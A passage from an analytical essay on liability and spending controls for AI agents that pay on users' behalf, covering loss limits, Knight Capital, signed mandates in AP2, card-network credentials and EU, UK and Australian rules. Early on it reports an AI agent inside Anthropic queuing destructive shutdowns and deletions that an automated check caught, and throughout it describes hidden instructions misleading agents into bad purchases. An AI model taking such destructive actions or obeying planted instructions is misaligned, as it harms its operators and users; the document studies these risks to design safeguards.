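Now suppose the mistakes have a common cause, such as hidden instructions on a popular website or an update that makes the agent misread prices. Every purchase could then be wrong until someone noticed, costing €20,000 in a day. If this happened on one day in 1,000, the average loss would again be €20 a day, but the whole loss would come at once.

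A developer with 1,000 such customers could owe them €20 million for a single day. If it has assets of €1 million, it can lose only a twentieth of what it owes, which in Shavell's model gives it too little reason to be careful. Insurance is also harder to provide, because when the same fault affects every customer, an insurer can't offset losses on some with good results from others.

One action can also affect many targets. Anthropic reports that Claude, working inside the company, tried to shut down processes on roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed AI training jobs on hundreds of chips. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A person approving each command would have had very few chances to prevent this damage, and might have been tired by then.

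Common faults, however, are much easier to find by sampling. If an employee checks 100 of the 10,000 purchases, spread evenly over 24 hours, the checks take about eight minutes. The employee will find an independent mistake only about once every ten days. But a fault that affects every purchase will appear in the next one checked, less than 15 minutes after it starts, by which time the company has lost at most €200.

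That assumes the employee notices the fault. If the employee had only a one in seven chance of catching it at each check, close to the rate in Anthropic's experiment, it would take seven checks on average. The fault would then last about an hour and 40 minutes and cost about €1,400.

### The most an agent can lose

Let B be the money left in the agent's budget, r the fastest rate at which the agent can spend, and T the time from the start of a fault until someone or something stops the payments. During that time the agent can spend at most r × T. It also can't spend more than B. Therefore

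loss ≤ min(B, r × T)

The company's agent spends €20,000 a day, or about €833 an hour. If the company caps spending at that hourly rate and takes three hours to detect a fault and stop the agent, it loses at most €2,500.

| Budget for the day | Maximum spending rate | Time to detect and stop | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | €833 an hour | 3 hours | €2,500 |
| €20,000 | €833 an hour | 15 minutes | €208 |
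| €20,000 | €8,333 an hour | 3 hours | €20,000 |
| €1,000 | €833 an hour | 3 hours | €1,000 |

The cap on the spending rate has to be enforced. An agent that usually spends €833 an hour may spend ten times as much when it malfunctions, as in the third row, and then only the budget limits the loss. A cap on each payment is not enough, because an agent limited to €2 per payment can make any number of payments. If the budget renews at €1,000 a day, a fault that nobody notices for 30 days can cost €30,000.

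The most useful limit depends on how the agent normally spends. Someone whose agent buys €200 of groceries a month can set a monthly budget only slightly above that. The company can't set a daily budget below €20,000 without blocking purchases it wants, so it has to rely on the rate cap and on stopping faults quickly. But the rate cap has to be high enough for busy hours. If the busiest hour is three times the average, the company needs a cap of €2,500 an hour to let all its good purchases through, and the same three-hour delay could then cost €7,500.

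Limits on payees can reduce the chance of a loss as well as its size. In Europe, remote card payments to trusted beneficiaries had a much lower fraud rate in 2024 than merchant-initiated transactions.

These limits also make later liability more workable. If each of the developer's 1,000 customers can lose at most €2,500 to a fault, the developer knows it needs €2.5 million in assets or insurance to refund them all. Without the limits, it would need €20 million for every day the fault went on. This calculation covers only money spent, not losses from acting on a wrong database result or any harm that a refund can't undo.

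### Limits on automated trading

Stock markets have dealt with fast software for much longer than online shops have. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits for a customer or the whole firm. The controls must also be designed to block duplicate orders and orders with abnormal prices or sizes. The broker has to review the controls regularly, and its chief executive has to certify them each year.

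The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, are similar. Firms must cap the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. They must also have a kill function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Neither the US rule nor the EU standards require a person to approve each order.

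The best-known failure of such controls happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted the shares, and it never retested the function.

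The forgotten server received 212 customer orders when the market opened on August 1, and it kept sending smaller orders for them without stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares unintentionally. It lost more than $460 million.

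Knight had several chances to prevent this. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace of the 45 minutes, the account would have passed that limit in about a second.

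Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but they were slow to detect the fault because their monitoring tool didn't show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. They were slow to stop it because Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While the system stayed connected, the technology team made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so those servers began running the old function too.

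In Shavell's model, a firm that pays for the harm it causes takes the right amount of care. Knight paid almost the whole direct cost of its mistake, yet the SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the loss. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data, and had fixed only that problem. Firms can underestimate rare and very large losses even when they will have to pay for them. Some other investors also bought or sold at worse prices than they would otherwise have got, because in 37 stocks the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight made more than half of the trades.

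The prior rule also failed. It had applied for about a year, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). A regulator that requires limits on AI agents would therefore need to test whether reaching the limit stops the agent.

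### A signed mandate, step by step

Limits on payments by AI agents can take the form of a signed mandate. The most detailed public design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, is now developing it further as a standard.

Suppose a customer wants a Friday flight to Lisbon for at most €500 and will not be available when the agent finds one. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase of this kind, which works as follows:

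1. The customer describes the trip, and the agent drafts two mandates. The *checkout mandate* says what the agent may buy. The *payment mandate* says how much it may pay, and can also say to whom and with which card.
2. A screen that runs ordinary program code, with no AI model involved, shows the drafts to the customer. The customer approves them with a check such as a fingerprint, and the program adds a digital signature, which others can verify and which becomes invalid if anyone changes the text. These mandates are "open", because they set conditions without naming a particular flight. They also identify the agent's own signing key, so that no other agent can use them.
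3. The agent finds a flight for €480. The airline sends it a signed checkout that lists the flight and the price.
4. The agent fills in a "closed" version of each mandate for this flight and signs both. Each includes a digital fingerprint of the airline's checkout, so a thief can't use the payment for a different order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which could be the customer's digital wallet. The wallet verifies the signatures, compares the payment with the customer's limits, and releases a payment token. The card network may carry out the same checks.
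6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the airline. The airline verifies that the order is the one it offered and that it meets the customer's conditions. The airline's payment processor verifies that the token is for this order.
7. The issuer approves or declines the payment in the usual way, and can still ask the customer to authenticate through 3-D Secure. The airline and its processor then send back signed receipts.

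The issuer doesn't have to read the customer's instructions unless it also runs the wallet. But it can learn that an agent is paying and whether the customer was present, according to PayPal's description of an earlier version of the protocol. A customer who is present at checkout can approve the final order, so no open mandate is needed. An airline that is unsure what the customer wants can make the agent bring the customer back to confirm.

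AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the planting of hidden instructions where an agent will read them. AP2 therefore treats every AI model in the process as a possible attacker and relies on ordinary code run by the other parties to enforce the limits.

### Which party enforces each limit

The protection depends on who verifies which mandate. If the agent tries to pay €520 for the flight, the wallet will reject the payment because the payment mandate sets a maximum of €500.

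If the agent chooses a Saturday flight for €480, the wallet will probably allow the payment. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, while the travel date belongs in the checkout mandate, which goes to the airline. The airline therefore has to enforce the date limit by refusing its own sale. An honest airline has some reason to do so, since the customer could otherwise dispute the charge with strong evidence.

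A criminal running a fake airline website can skip this check. The wallet can stop the payment if the customer has signed a list of permitted airlines. Without a list, the payment looks like any other payment of €480. The same kind of list would help the small business in RUSI's example, whose agent pays a fraudster named in an invoice.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out the limits a user can sign, including a range for each payment, a total budget, permitted payees and cards, a period of validity, and how often the agent may use the mandate. Enforcing a total budget requires adding up all earlier payments. A single merchant can't do that because it sees only its own sales, so the job naturally falls to the wallet or the network.

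The protocol is less suited to the company with 10,000 purchases a day. A mandate can allow one use per day, week or longer period, or it can allow use "on demand". The company would have to choose "on demand". It could still sign a budget, but its spending rate, the r in the loss formula, would have no limit unless the wallet added one. Developers can define new kinds of limit under the protocol, and an hourly cap would be an obvious addition.

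Another weak point is that an agent could use a one-time mandate more than once, for example by presenting the same permission for one ticket to two airlines at once. Under AP2, the agent's own software is supposed to wait until the first attempt has been rejected before it tries again. AP2 allows wallets and networks to refuse overlapping attempts but doesn't require them to. A wallet that refused them might have stopped Muse from booking the same hotel stay twice.

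### Visa's and Mastercard's agent credentials

Of the two largest card networks, Visa has a system that mainly helps a shop identify the agent it is dealing with, while Mastercard's mainly records what the cardholder allowed.

Online shops have long blocked automated visitors, many of which copy prices or test stolen cards. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how a shop can let approved agents in. The agent signs its request digitally, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the shop compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent also indicates whether it is browsing or buying, and can pass on whether the customer already has an account there.

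In Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, each signature works only for one shop's website and one purpose, either browsing or payment. It includes the time and a session number, so a thief who copies it can't use it later. But an approved agent that books a Saturday flight by mistake can still have a valid signature, because the signature doesn't show that the customer wanted that particular purchase.

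Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, is closer to AP2 and compatible with it. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) explains that it links the cardholder's identity, their instructions to the agent, and the resulting purchase in one record, and that each party sees only the details it needs. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes the specification as a draft and says the record gives evidence that the agent stayed within what the user delegated. With this record, the airline could show that the customer had allowed any day, or the customer could show that they had asked for Friday.

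A shop could use both systems, because one identifies the agent and the other identifies its instructions. The networks are also becoming more alike. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Ant International began work on a common way to identify and verify shopping agents, though each company keeps its own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026).

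Work on sharing the customer's instructions is at an earlier stage. EMVCo, the technical body behind the specifications for chip cards and 3-D Secure, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments made by agents. The framework would let the parties to a payment find out what the customer authorized, information they don't routinely exchange today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

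### The mandate as evidence in a dispute

A signed mandate is better evidence than the developer's statement for a bank that can't see the customer's conversation with the agent. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, whoever examines a dispute recalculates the digital fingerprints, verifies the signatures, and confirms that the mandates and receipts refer to the same order. If these checks pass, the records show what the customer approved, what the airline offered, and what the agent accepted.

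A signed limit would quickly settle disputes over how much the agent was allowed to spend. If the agent paid more than the customer signed for, either the wallet failed to enforce the limit or somebody bypassed it. If the customer signed a limit of €600 and later remembers it as €500, the airline and the bank can prove it was €600.

The bank may still have trouble getting the records. It can obtain the payment mandate from the wallet or the network, but only the agent or the merchant is expected to hold the checkout mandate, which contains the travel date. AP2 describes an automatic way to retrieve it as very useful but leaves that for later. It also does not specify how long anyone must keep the records or how they affect who pays.

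Even a complete record can't show that the agent understood the request. The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should work out what the customer wants. Suppose the customer asks for a Friday flight and the agent drafts "any flight to Lisbon this week, up to €500". If the customer approves this without reading it closely, the signature is genuine and a Saturday flight complies with the mandate. The protocol requires the agent to tell the customer what it understood, but this helps only if the customer pays attention. One approval that covers a whole task may get more attention than the fiftieth request of the day, but people also click through long terms they see only once.

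The record can't prove that the agent wasn't deceived, either. If a fake review or hidden text leads the agent to pick a worse flight within the customer's limits, every signature will still be valid. A fake airline can sign its checkout too. The record also can't show that the agent chose sensibly among the options the customer allowed, as with the one-hour connection.

A company could still use a signed mandate to blame the customer, as happened with correct PINs in Anderson's cases. The risk is greatest with broad mandates, because almost anything the agent does will fall within them. A developer that drafts the mandate and wants to avoid refunds has a reason to make it broad. A dispute rule could reduce that incentive by making the developer responsible for drafts that differ from what the customer asked for, but someone would have to keep a record of the conversation as well as the mandate.

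## Mixed regimes that regulators have adopted or considered

A signed mandate can show what a user allowed, but a law or a contract still has to settle who pays when something goes wrong. Most payment regimes combine checks beforehand with liability afterwards. They differ in what must happen before a payment, who pays if it causes a loss, and what makes the rule stricter. The EU's low-risk exemption, for example, becomes stricter after two quarters of high fraud.

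Some of these regimes already bind firms, while others exist only in speeches and legal commentary. Here, a rule is *in force* if firms must follow it now, *agreed* if lawmakers have settled the text but it doesn't apply yet, *proposed* if a regulator has announced plans to develop it, and *merely discussed* if officials or lawyers have only raised the idea.

### Refunds for fake bank calls in the EU

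The EU's Payment Services Regulation is agreed. The European Parliament's economic committee backed it again on December 1, 2026, before the full Parliament's vote on December 14. According to The Portugal Brief, most of the regulation's rules would apply 21 months after it enters into force. If it enters into force in January 2027, banks would have to follow those rules from about October 2028.

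The regulation's best-known change concerns fraudsters who pretend to be the customer's bank. Under the Council of the European Union's April 2026 compromise text, the bank must refund the consumer in full, with no cap, even though the consumer authorized the payment. The refund is due only if the fraudster used a channel that appears to be the bank's own, such as its phone number or email address, and the consumer tells the bank without undue delay and reports the fraud to the police.

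The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer, and it has to prove them. Before deciding that a consumer was grossly negligent, it must ask for their account of what happened, and it can't treat silence as proof.

Under PSD2, the customer who moved €5,000 to a "safe account" probably gets nothing. Under the new rule, she gets it all back if the call seemed to come from her bank's number. If the caller used an unknown number and claimed to work for the bank, her right to a refund is doubtful. The Portugal Brief points out that the rule excludes scams in which the scammer poses as a relative, a police officer, a courier or an investment adviser.

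The reason for drawing the line there is economic. A bank can act against the misuse of its own channels, and the text requires it to have safeguards. It can do much less about a stranger who pretends to be someone's daughter. Because banks don't control the phone network, the text also requires telecoms companies to detect and prevent faked caller numbers.

The refund depends on someone having manipulated the consumer, but if an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in a fraudster's email sent in the bank's name, the consumer may never have seen the message. Another article may help, because it treats a payment as unauthorized if a third party "initiated or modified" it without the user's consent. The text doesn't settle how this applies to RUSI's example of the fraudulent invoice. The business could argue that the fraudster modified the payment by changing the bank details, and the bank could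 reply that the agent, which had permission to pay, chose the account itself.

### Paying for failed monitoring

A less publicised part of the regulation could matter more, because it covers many kinds of fraud. Both providers must monitor each payment, and the text sets out what happens if one of them finds something wrong:

1. The payer's provider checks the payment before carrying it out, using earlier payments and online access to the account.
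2. If it has objective reasons to suspect fraud, it must suspend the payment. It can't rely only on the fact that the payment is unusual, or only on a mismatch between the payee's name and the account.
3. It explains the risk to the payer, asks for any information it needs, and decides whether to go ahead. For an instant transfer, it can decide without contacting the payer and must report a refusal within ten seconds.
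4. The payee's provider checks the payment before releasing the money. If the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible", it must send the money back.

The payer's provider must refund the payer unless it can show that both providers monitored the payment. The payer also bears no loss if the payer's provider had objective reasons to suspect fraud but let the payment through, or if the payee's provider ignored clear signs of fraud. The only exception is for payers who acted fraudulently. A customer who sends €5,000 to a fake investment adviser has no right to a refund for impersonation, but can still get the money back if the bank ignored a warning.

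This works like the negligence rule in Shavell's model, since the bank pays only if it took too little care, but here the bank has to prove it met the standard. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a summary of the agreement that negotiators reached in November 2025, says that a provider without appropriate fraud prevention will have to cover its customers' losses.

One weakness is that a bank with a poor monitoring system may seldom have reason to suspect fraud. The text limits this by requiring every system to consider at least basic factors, such as stolen credentials, the amount, known types of fraud and signs of malware. A bank that meets these requirements with a mediocre model could still escape liability for frauds that a better model would have caught.

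Banks may also be too cautious, because releasing a fraudulent payment may mean refunding €5,000, while suspending a genuine one loses only a little goodwill. The text therefore forbids a bank to refuse a payment that meets the terms of the customer's contract unless the law gives it grounds. This could protect people who use agents, since an unusual payment, such as one made from a new device at three in the morning, wouldn't justify a refusal on that basis alone.

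Monitoring may also miss the best evidence about an agent's payment. The text lists the data that providers may use, including the payer's usual behaviour, the device and the payee, but it doesn't list the customer's instructions to the agent. A bank could thoroughly check a €480 payment for a flight and still not learn that the customer had asked for a Friday flight.

### Spending limits set by the customer

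The regulation would also give customers the right to cap the amount of each payment or the total over a period, with separate limits for different payment instruments. These standing limits make an agent's losses predictable. A bank couldn't change them on its own, and it would have to reject any payment that exceeded them.

Suppose someone gives a shopping agent its own virtual card with a limit of €200 a month. If the card counts as a separate instrument, the bank has to enforce that limit whatever the agent does. Raising the limit remotely requires strong customer authentication, which the agent can't complete, and the increase takes effect only after four hours. The Portugal Brief explains that customers may shorten or remove this delay, but only after waiting out the existing one. A fraudster who persuades a customer to raise the limit must therefore keep up the deception for hours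 instead of minutes.

The right covers only amounts. Banks would not have to offer a list of permitted shops, so the agent could still send the whole €200 to a fake shop.

### What online platforms would owe

Many scams begin with an advertisement or a post. According to the European Parliament, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it will have to compensate a payment provider that has refunded the victim. The two articles on platforms in the April text don't contain this duty, so how a bank would recover its money is less clear than Parliament's announcement suggests.

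Those articles do impose duties beforehand. Payment providers must report fraudulent content to the service that hosts it. The largest platforms and search engines must set up dedicated channels for exchanging information with payment providers and warn users about new scams. They must also ask anyone advertising a financial service for proof of authorization, try to verify it, and refuse the advertisement if the advertiser provides none.

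Under the Parliament's description, a platform would become liable only after being notified of a fraud. If ten people each lose €5,000 to a fake investment advertisement and the platform is notified after the third loss, it could owe compensation for at most the last seven, and only for those whose banks had refunded them. Victims of fake investments have no right to a refund for impersonation, so banks would refund them mainly when monitoring had failed. The platform's liability may therefore cover only a small part of the fraud it helps to spread.

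The developer of an AI agent would have these duties only if its service counted as a very large platform or search engine. Another article makes technology companies liable to banks and merchants, up to the amount of the payment, if they fail to support strong customer authentication. That could apply to a developer that runs a face scan for a bank, but it wouldn't make the developer pay for an authenticated purchase of the wrong flight.

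### Reimbursement in the UK

The UK has gone further in protecting tricked payers. Since October 2024, payment providers have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which someone is deceived into sending a bank transfer. According to RUSI, the rule covers consumers, charities and very small businesses. It applies whether the fraudster posed as a bank, a tradesperson or a romantic partner.

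The rule took effect with a cap of £85,000 per claim. The sending provider refunds the customer and recovers half from the receiving provider. The sending provider can deduct up to £100, unless the customer was vulnerable to the scam. It can also refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud.

The British and European rules therefore protect different people. A customer who sends £5,000 to a fake investment adviser gets at least £4,900 back in Britain but no automatic refund under the EU's new regulation. A home buyer who sends £200,000 to someone posing as their bank would recover at most £85,000 in Britain, but the whole sum under the EU rule.

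Splitting the cost gives the receiving provider a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. It can see when a new account takes in large sums and empties within minutes, which the sender's bank can't. But under an equal split, each provider saves only half of the losses it prevents. If the receiving provider could stop £1,000 of fraud by spending £600, it would save itself only £500, so it would not voluntarily take the precaution even though the fraud prevented exceeds the cost.

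In the rule's first three months, victims got back 86 percent of the money they lost to scams it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule. In the EEA, customers bore 85 percent of losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024. The two figures cover different sets of payments, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the rule moved losses from customers to providers. Neither figure measures whether providers prevented more fraud as a result.

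The British rule has the same problem with agents as the European one. RUSI explains that it defines a scam as deceiving or persuading a *consumer*, which leaves unclear what happens if the fraudster deceives software. The small business whose agent paid the fraudulent invoice is the type of customer who can get a refund. But its bank could refuse a refund for an unauthorized payment by calling the payment authorized, and refuse a refund for a scam by saying that nobody deceived the owner.

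RUSI describes a case that shows how arbitrary the result could be. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters built copies, and a scam-checking service found some of them in ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions. A customer who follows such a link and sends a bank transfer has been deceived and can claim reimbursement, but may have no claim if an agent finds the site and sends the transfer. Card payments fall outside the reimbursement rule, so a customer whose agent pays by card would have to try a chargeback.

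### British plans for agents

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has announced that it will develop rules for agentic finance. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the proposed framework would cover agents' identity, the authority that users delegate to them, accountability, and how agents carry out transactions.

In November, the FCA explained what it expects of firms in the meantime. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplied it. The firm must understand how much freedom the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

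Firms also have to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. They need a way to recognise an agent, find out what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do, and help the customer if something goes wrong. The FCA asks them to consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. That leaves much of the decision to the firms. While liability is unclear, a cautious bank may refuse such payments, as Citi did in the United States.

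An AI developer may need the FCA's authorization for payment services, credit broking or financial advice, depending on what its agent does, even if it calls itself a technology company. The authorization applies to the firm, so the regulator can examine a developer once instead of requiring a check on each payment its agent makes. The FCA says it will keep assessing these services as they change.

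Shortly before the November guidance, the FCA and its partners in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum published a joint statement on personal AI agents. The forum also includes the regulators for competition, data protection and communications (DRCF, *The future of agentic AI*). That breadth makes sense because an agent that books a flight makes a payment, handles personal data and chooses between competing sellers.

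British officials have been moving away from the idea that a person should approve every action an agent takes. In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Rathi (2026) said that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation. A few days later, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that relying on a human "for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic", according to *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

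Pinsent Masons suggests dividing authorization into two stages. The user first sets the agent's limits, such as a budget of £100 a month. The second stage, after a payment, is to check whether it fell within those limits. If the agent spends £120, the company that deployed it might have to take some responsibility. The idea has only been discussed, but it would settle the case of the €520 flight, where it is unclear under current law whether a private limit binds the bank. It would help with the Saturday flight only if the limits included the date.

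The firm also expects regulators to extend reimbursement to cases where someone manipulates an agent, perhaps with the developer paying if its software had a security flaw. Merchants might have to verify an agent's authority before selling to it, and users might get a right to pause an agent or a cooling-off period to reverse its purchases. A cooling-off period would be the most direct remedy for an honest mistake, because nobody would have to prove whose fault it was. But it would also move the cost of careless agents to merchants, who did not choose them.

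Any of these rules would need better records. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, describes three kinds of data that agents need: the user's goal, what the agent could see, and what happened as a result. For the flight to Lisbon, these would be the request to fly on a Friday, the fares on the airline's page, and the ticket the agent bought. With all three, an investigator could tell whether a vague instruction, a misleading website, or a faulty agent caused an error.

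Regulators "on opposite sides of the world" spoke on the same day in November about keeping institutions accountable for their own agents and checking the authority of customers' agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026).

### Australia's fraud threshold

Australia's card industry lets a merchant decide whether to authenticate payments until its fraud becomes too high, whereas the EU requires authentication unless a provider with low fraud exempts the payment. The Australian Payments Network runs the industry's framework, which dates from July 2019 and is in force.

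As introduced, the framework applied two tests to a merchant's online card payments. A merchant failed if fraud in a quarter came to more than A$50,000 and also exceeded 0.2 percent of its sales, or 20 basis points. After two such quarters in a row, it had to use strong authentication. These hypothetical merchants show how the tests work together:

| Online card sales in each quarter | Fraud in each quarter | Fraud rate | Must the merchant authenticate after two quarters? |
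|---|---|---|---|
| A$5 million | A$40,000 | 0.8% | No, because the amount is too small |
| A$100 million | A$150,000 | 0.15% | No, because the rate is too low |
| A$100 million | A$250,000 | 0.25% | Yes |

The A$50,000 minimum spares small shops the cost of authentication, but it also lets a small shop have four times the permitted fraud rate indefinitely. For a merchant with less than A$25 million in quarterly sales, that minimum determines whether authentication is required.

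The framework has had modest results. Australia's remote fraud rate was still close to 20 basis points in 2023, almost twice the European rate. Other security measures may explain some of the fall since 2019. If the average merchant is close to the threshold, the rule can remove the worst cases without lowering the average much further.

The two approaches treat newcomers differently. A European provider needs a record of low fraud before it can use the risk-based exemption, while an Australian merchant with no record can start selling without authentication. Applied to AI agents, the European approach would make each new developer ask users to approve payments until it had shown its agent was reliable. The Australian approach would let the developer start without approvals and add them if its agent performed badly.

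### Private promises in the United States

The American mixed regime consists mostly of existing liability rules, along with private thresholds such as Visa's limits on fraud and disputes. As of January 2026, federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on consumer payments made by agents. Regulators have since begun to examine banks' terms for agents.

Companies can also choose to compensate customers afterwards for losses that the law leaves with them, as American Express does with its purchase protection for agents. American Express is well placed to offer this because it often acts as issuer, card network and acquirer at once. In that position it can see both the cardholder's and the merchant's history, and it keeps most of the benefit of preventing a loss.

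A private promise to protect purchases can start much sooner than a law. The company making it can price it, restrict it to agents it trusts, and end it if claims become too expensive. Those conditions can work like authorization beforehand, because if cardholders prefer agents whose purchases are protected, developers have a reason to meet the company's requirements even though no law requires it.

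But customers have only the rights the terms give them. A promise like this helps with the Saturday flight only if it covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. If it excluded purchases within the user's limits, it would leave out many of the disputes that are hardest to settle under current law.

### Whether refunds make users careless

Banks often object that people who expect a refund will take less care. If that effect were strong, leaving losses with customers should keep fraud down. But EconoTimes reports that fraud in Ireland rose by more than a quarter in 2025, although customers bore most of the losses. Payer manipulation across the EEA also grew under similar conditions. The prospect of losing money evidently doesn't protect people from a skilled fraudster. These figures don't disprove the objection, though, because fraud might have grown faster with full refunds.

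The EU's refund for impersonation leaves customers some incentive to be careful, because they can lose the refund if they are grossly negligent. The monitoring rules leave less incentive, because even a grossly negligent customer gets the money back if the bank fails to monitor the payment. This is unlikely to make many people careless, since customers can't know in advance that the bank will fail to monitor a payment.

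Britain's £100 deduction is 2 percent of a £5,000 loss, so it probably does little to make people check large payments. It mainly affects small claims. The cap leaves customers with a substantial risk only on payments above £85,000. Australia's threshold hardly affects how careful cardholders are, because it regulates merchants and doesn't change what cardholders get back.

The objection is stronger for agents. A user may be unable to spot a hidden instruction, but can easily choose how much the agent can spend. With a full refund, the user has no financial reason to set a limit of €200 instead of €2,000. A fixed deduction of €50 doesn't help, because the user pays €50 under either limit if the whole amount is lost. If the user bore 10 percent of the loss, the lower limit would reduce their share from €200 to €20.

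Britain's proposed framework could allow for this, since it will cover delegated authority as well as accountability. Two-stage authorization would also allow for it, by holding users to the limits they set. A private guarantee like American Express's has an additional problem. People with unreliable agents have the most to gain from it, so the company would need to exclude those agents or charge more for them.

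### Whether thresholds act too late

A threshold based on past fraud can't prevent the losses that trigger it. If an Australian merchant with A$100 million of quarterly sales has a fraud rate of 0.5 percent, criminals take A$1 million over two quarters before the merchant has to authenticate anyone. The EU also lets providers exceed its fraud limits for exempt payments for two quarters, but they have to qualify for the exemption first.

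Rare disasters may never trigger the rule. Suppose a faulty agent sends A$2 million to fraudsters in one day through the same merchant. The merchant's fraud rate for that quarter would be at least 2 percent, ten times the threshold, but the merchant would never have to authenticate if the next quarter were normal. Quarterly thresholds suit frequent small losses, while a fault like Knight Capital's needs a limit that acts within seconds.

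Agents' purchases may also be too few to affect a merchant's overall fraud rate. At their Black Friday share of one order in 6,150, a merchant with a million orders would have about 163 from agents. If 10 percent of those were fraudulent, they would add only about 0.16 basis points to its fraud rate by number. For a threshold to work for agents, a regulator would have to count their purchases separately and include wrong purchases as well as fraud.

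The EU's monitoring rule avoids the delay because a bank must act on the first suspicious payment, though the bank may still miss a new kind of fraud that its system doesn't recognise. Platform liability, as the European Parliament describes it, takes effect late because someone has to report the content first. Under British reimbursement, providers pay from the first covered loss, so they have a reason to act before regulators have collected any figures. The speed of the FCA's continuing assessment of agents would depend on how soon the FCA learns about faults. A private guarantor like American Express sees each claim as it arrives and could drop a bad agent within days, if its terms allow it.

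| Regime and status | What must happen beforehand | Who pays afterwards | What tightens the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU refund for bank impersonation: agreed | The bank protects its channels; the customer usually authenticates | The bank, with no cap, unless the consumer was fraudulent or grossly negligent | No set trigger |
| EU payment monitoring: agreed | Both providers screen the payment | A provider that fails to monitor or ignores good reasons for suspicion | Signs of fraud in a particular payment |
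| EU platform liability: announced as agreed, but absent from the April text's articles on platforms | Large platforms check financial advertisers | The platform, if the bank has refunded the victim | A report of fraudulent content that the platform leaves online |
| UK reimbursement: in force | No new check on each payment | The two providers equally, up to £85,000 per claim at launch | No set trigger |
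| UK framework for agents: proposed | Probably checks on an agent's identity and authority | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
| UK two-stage authorization: merely discussed | The user sets limits | Possibly the agent's deployer, if the agent exceeds them | A payment outside the limits |
| Australian card framework: in force | Nothing extra for merchants below the threshold | Card network rules decide | At launch, two quarters with fraud above A$50,000 and 0.2% of sales |
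| US card rules: in force | Firms mostly choose their own checks | Issuer or merchant, above the consumer's capped share | Card network limits on fraud and disputes |
| American Express protection for agents: private promise | Whatever its terms require | American Express, for purchases that its terms cover | A change in its terms |

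## Agent actions other than payments

Most of what AI agents do is something other than buying, such as sending messages, changing files or using other organisations' computers. A mistake in one of these actions can harm someone who never agreed to deal with the agent, and the loss may have no obvious price.

Five features of card payments make it practical to let them go through and decide later who pays for fraud. The loss is usually close to the amount charged. The victim can find the charge on a statement. A bank or another solvent firm handles the payment and can refund the victim even if the thief has disappeared. A refund undoes most of the harm. Fraud cases are common and similar enough for banks to predict the losses and cover them from their fees. Without these features, liability tends to fail in the ways Shavell described, because victims don't sue or injurers can't pay.

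| Feature | Card payment | Message to the wrong person | Deletion of a company's data | Entry into a system without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known amount | Yes | Rarely | Only with a good backup | Rarely |
| Identifiable victim | Yes | Often, but the victim may never find out | Yes | Only once someone discovers the entry |
| Solvent intermediary | Usually | No | Sometimes, within the limits of a contract | No |
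| Reversible | Mostly | Not once someone has read it | Only with a good backup | The owner can close the gap but can't recall copied information |
| Many comparable events | Yes | Many messages, but very different harms | Few | Few |

### Messages and deleted data

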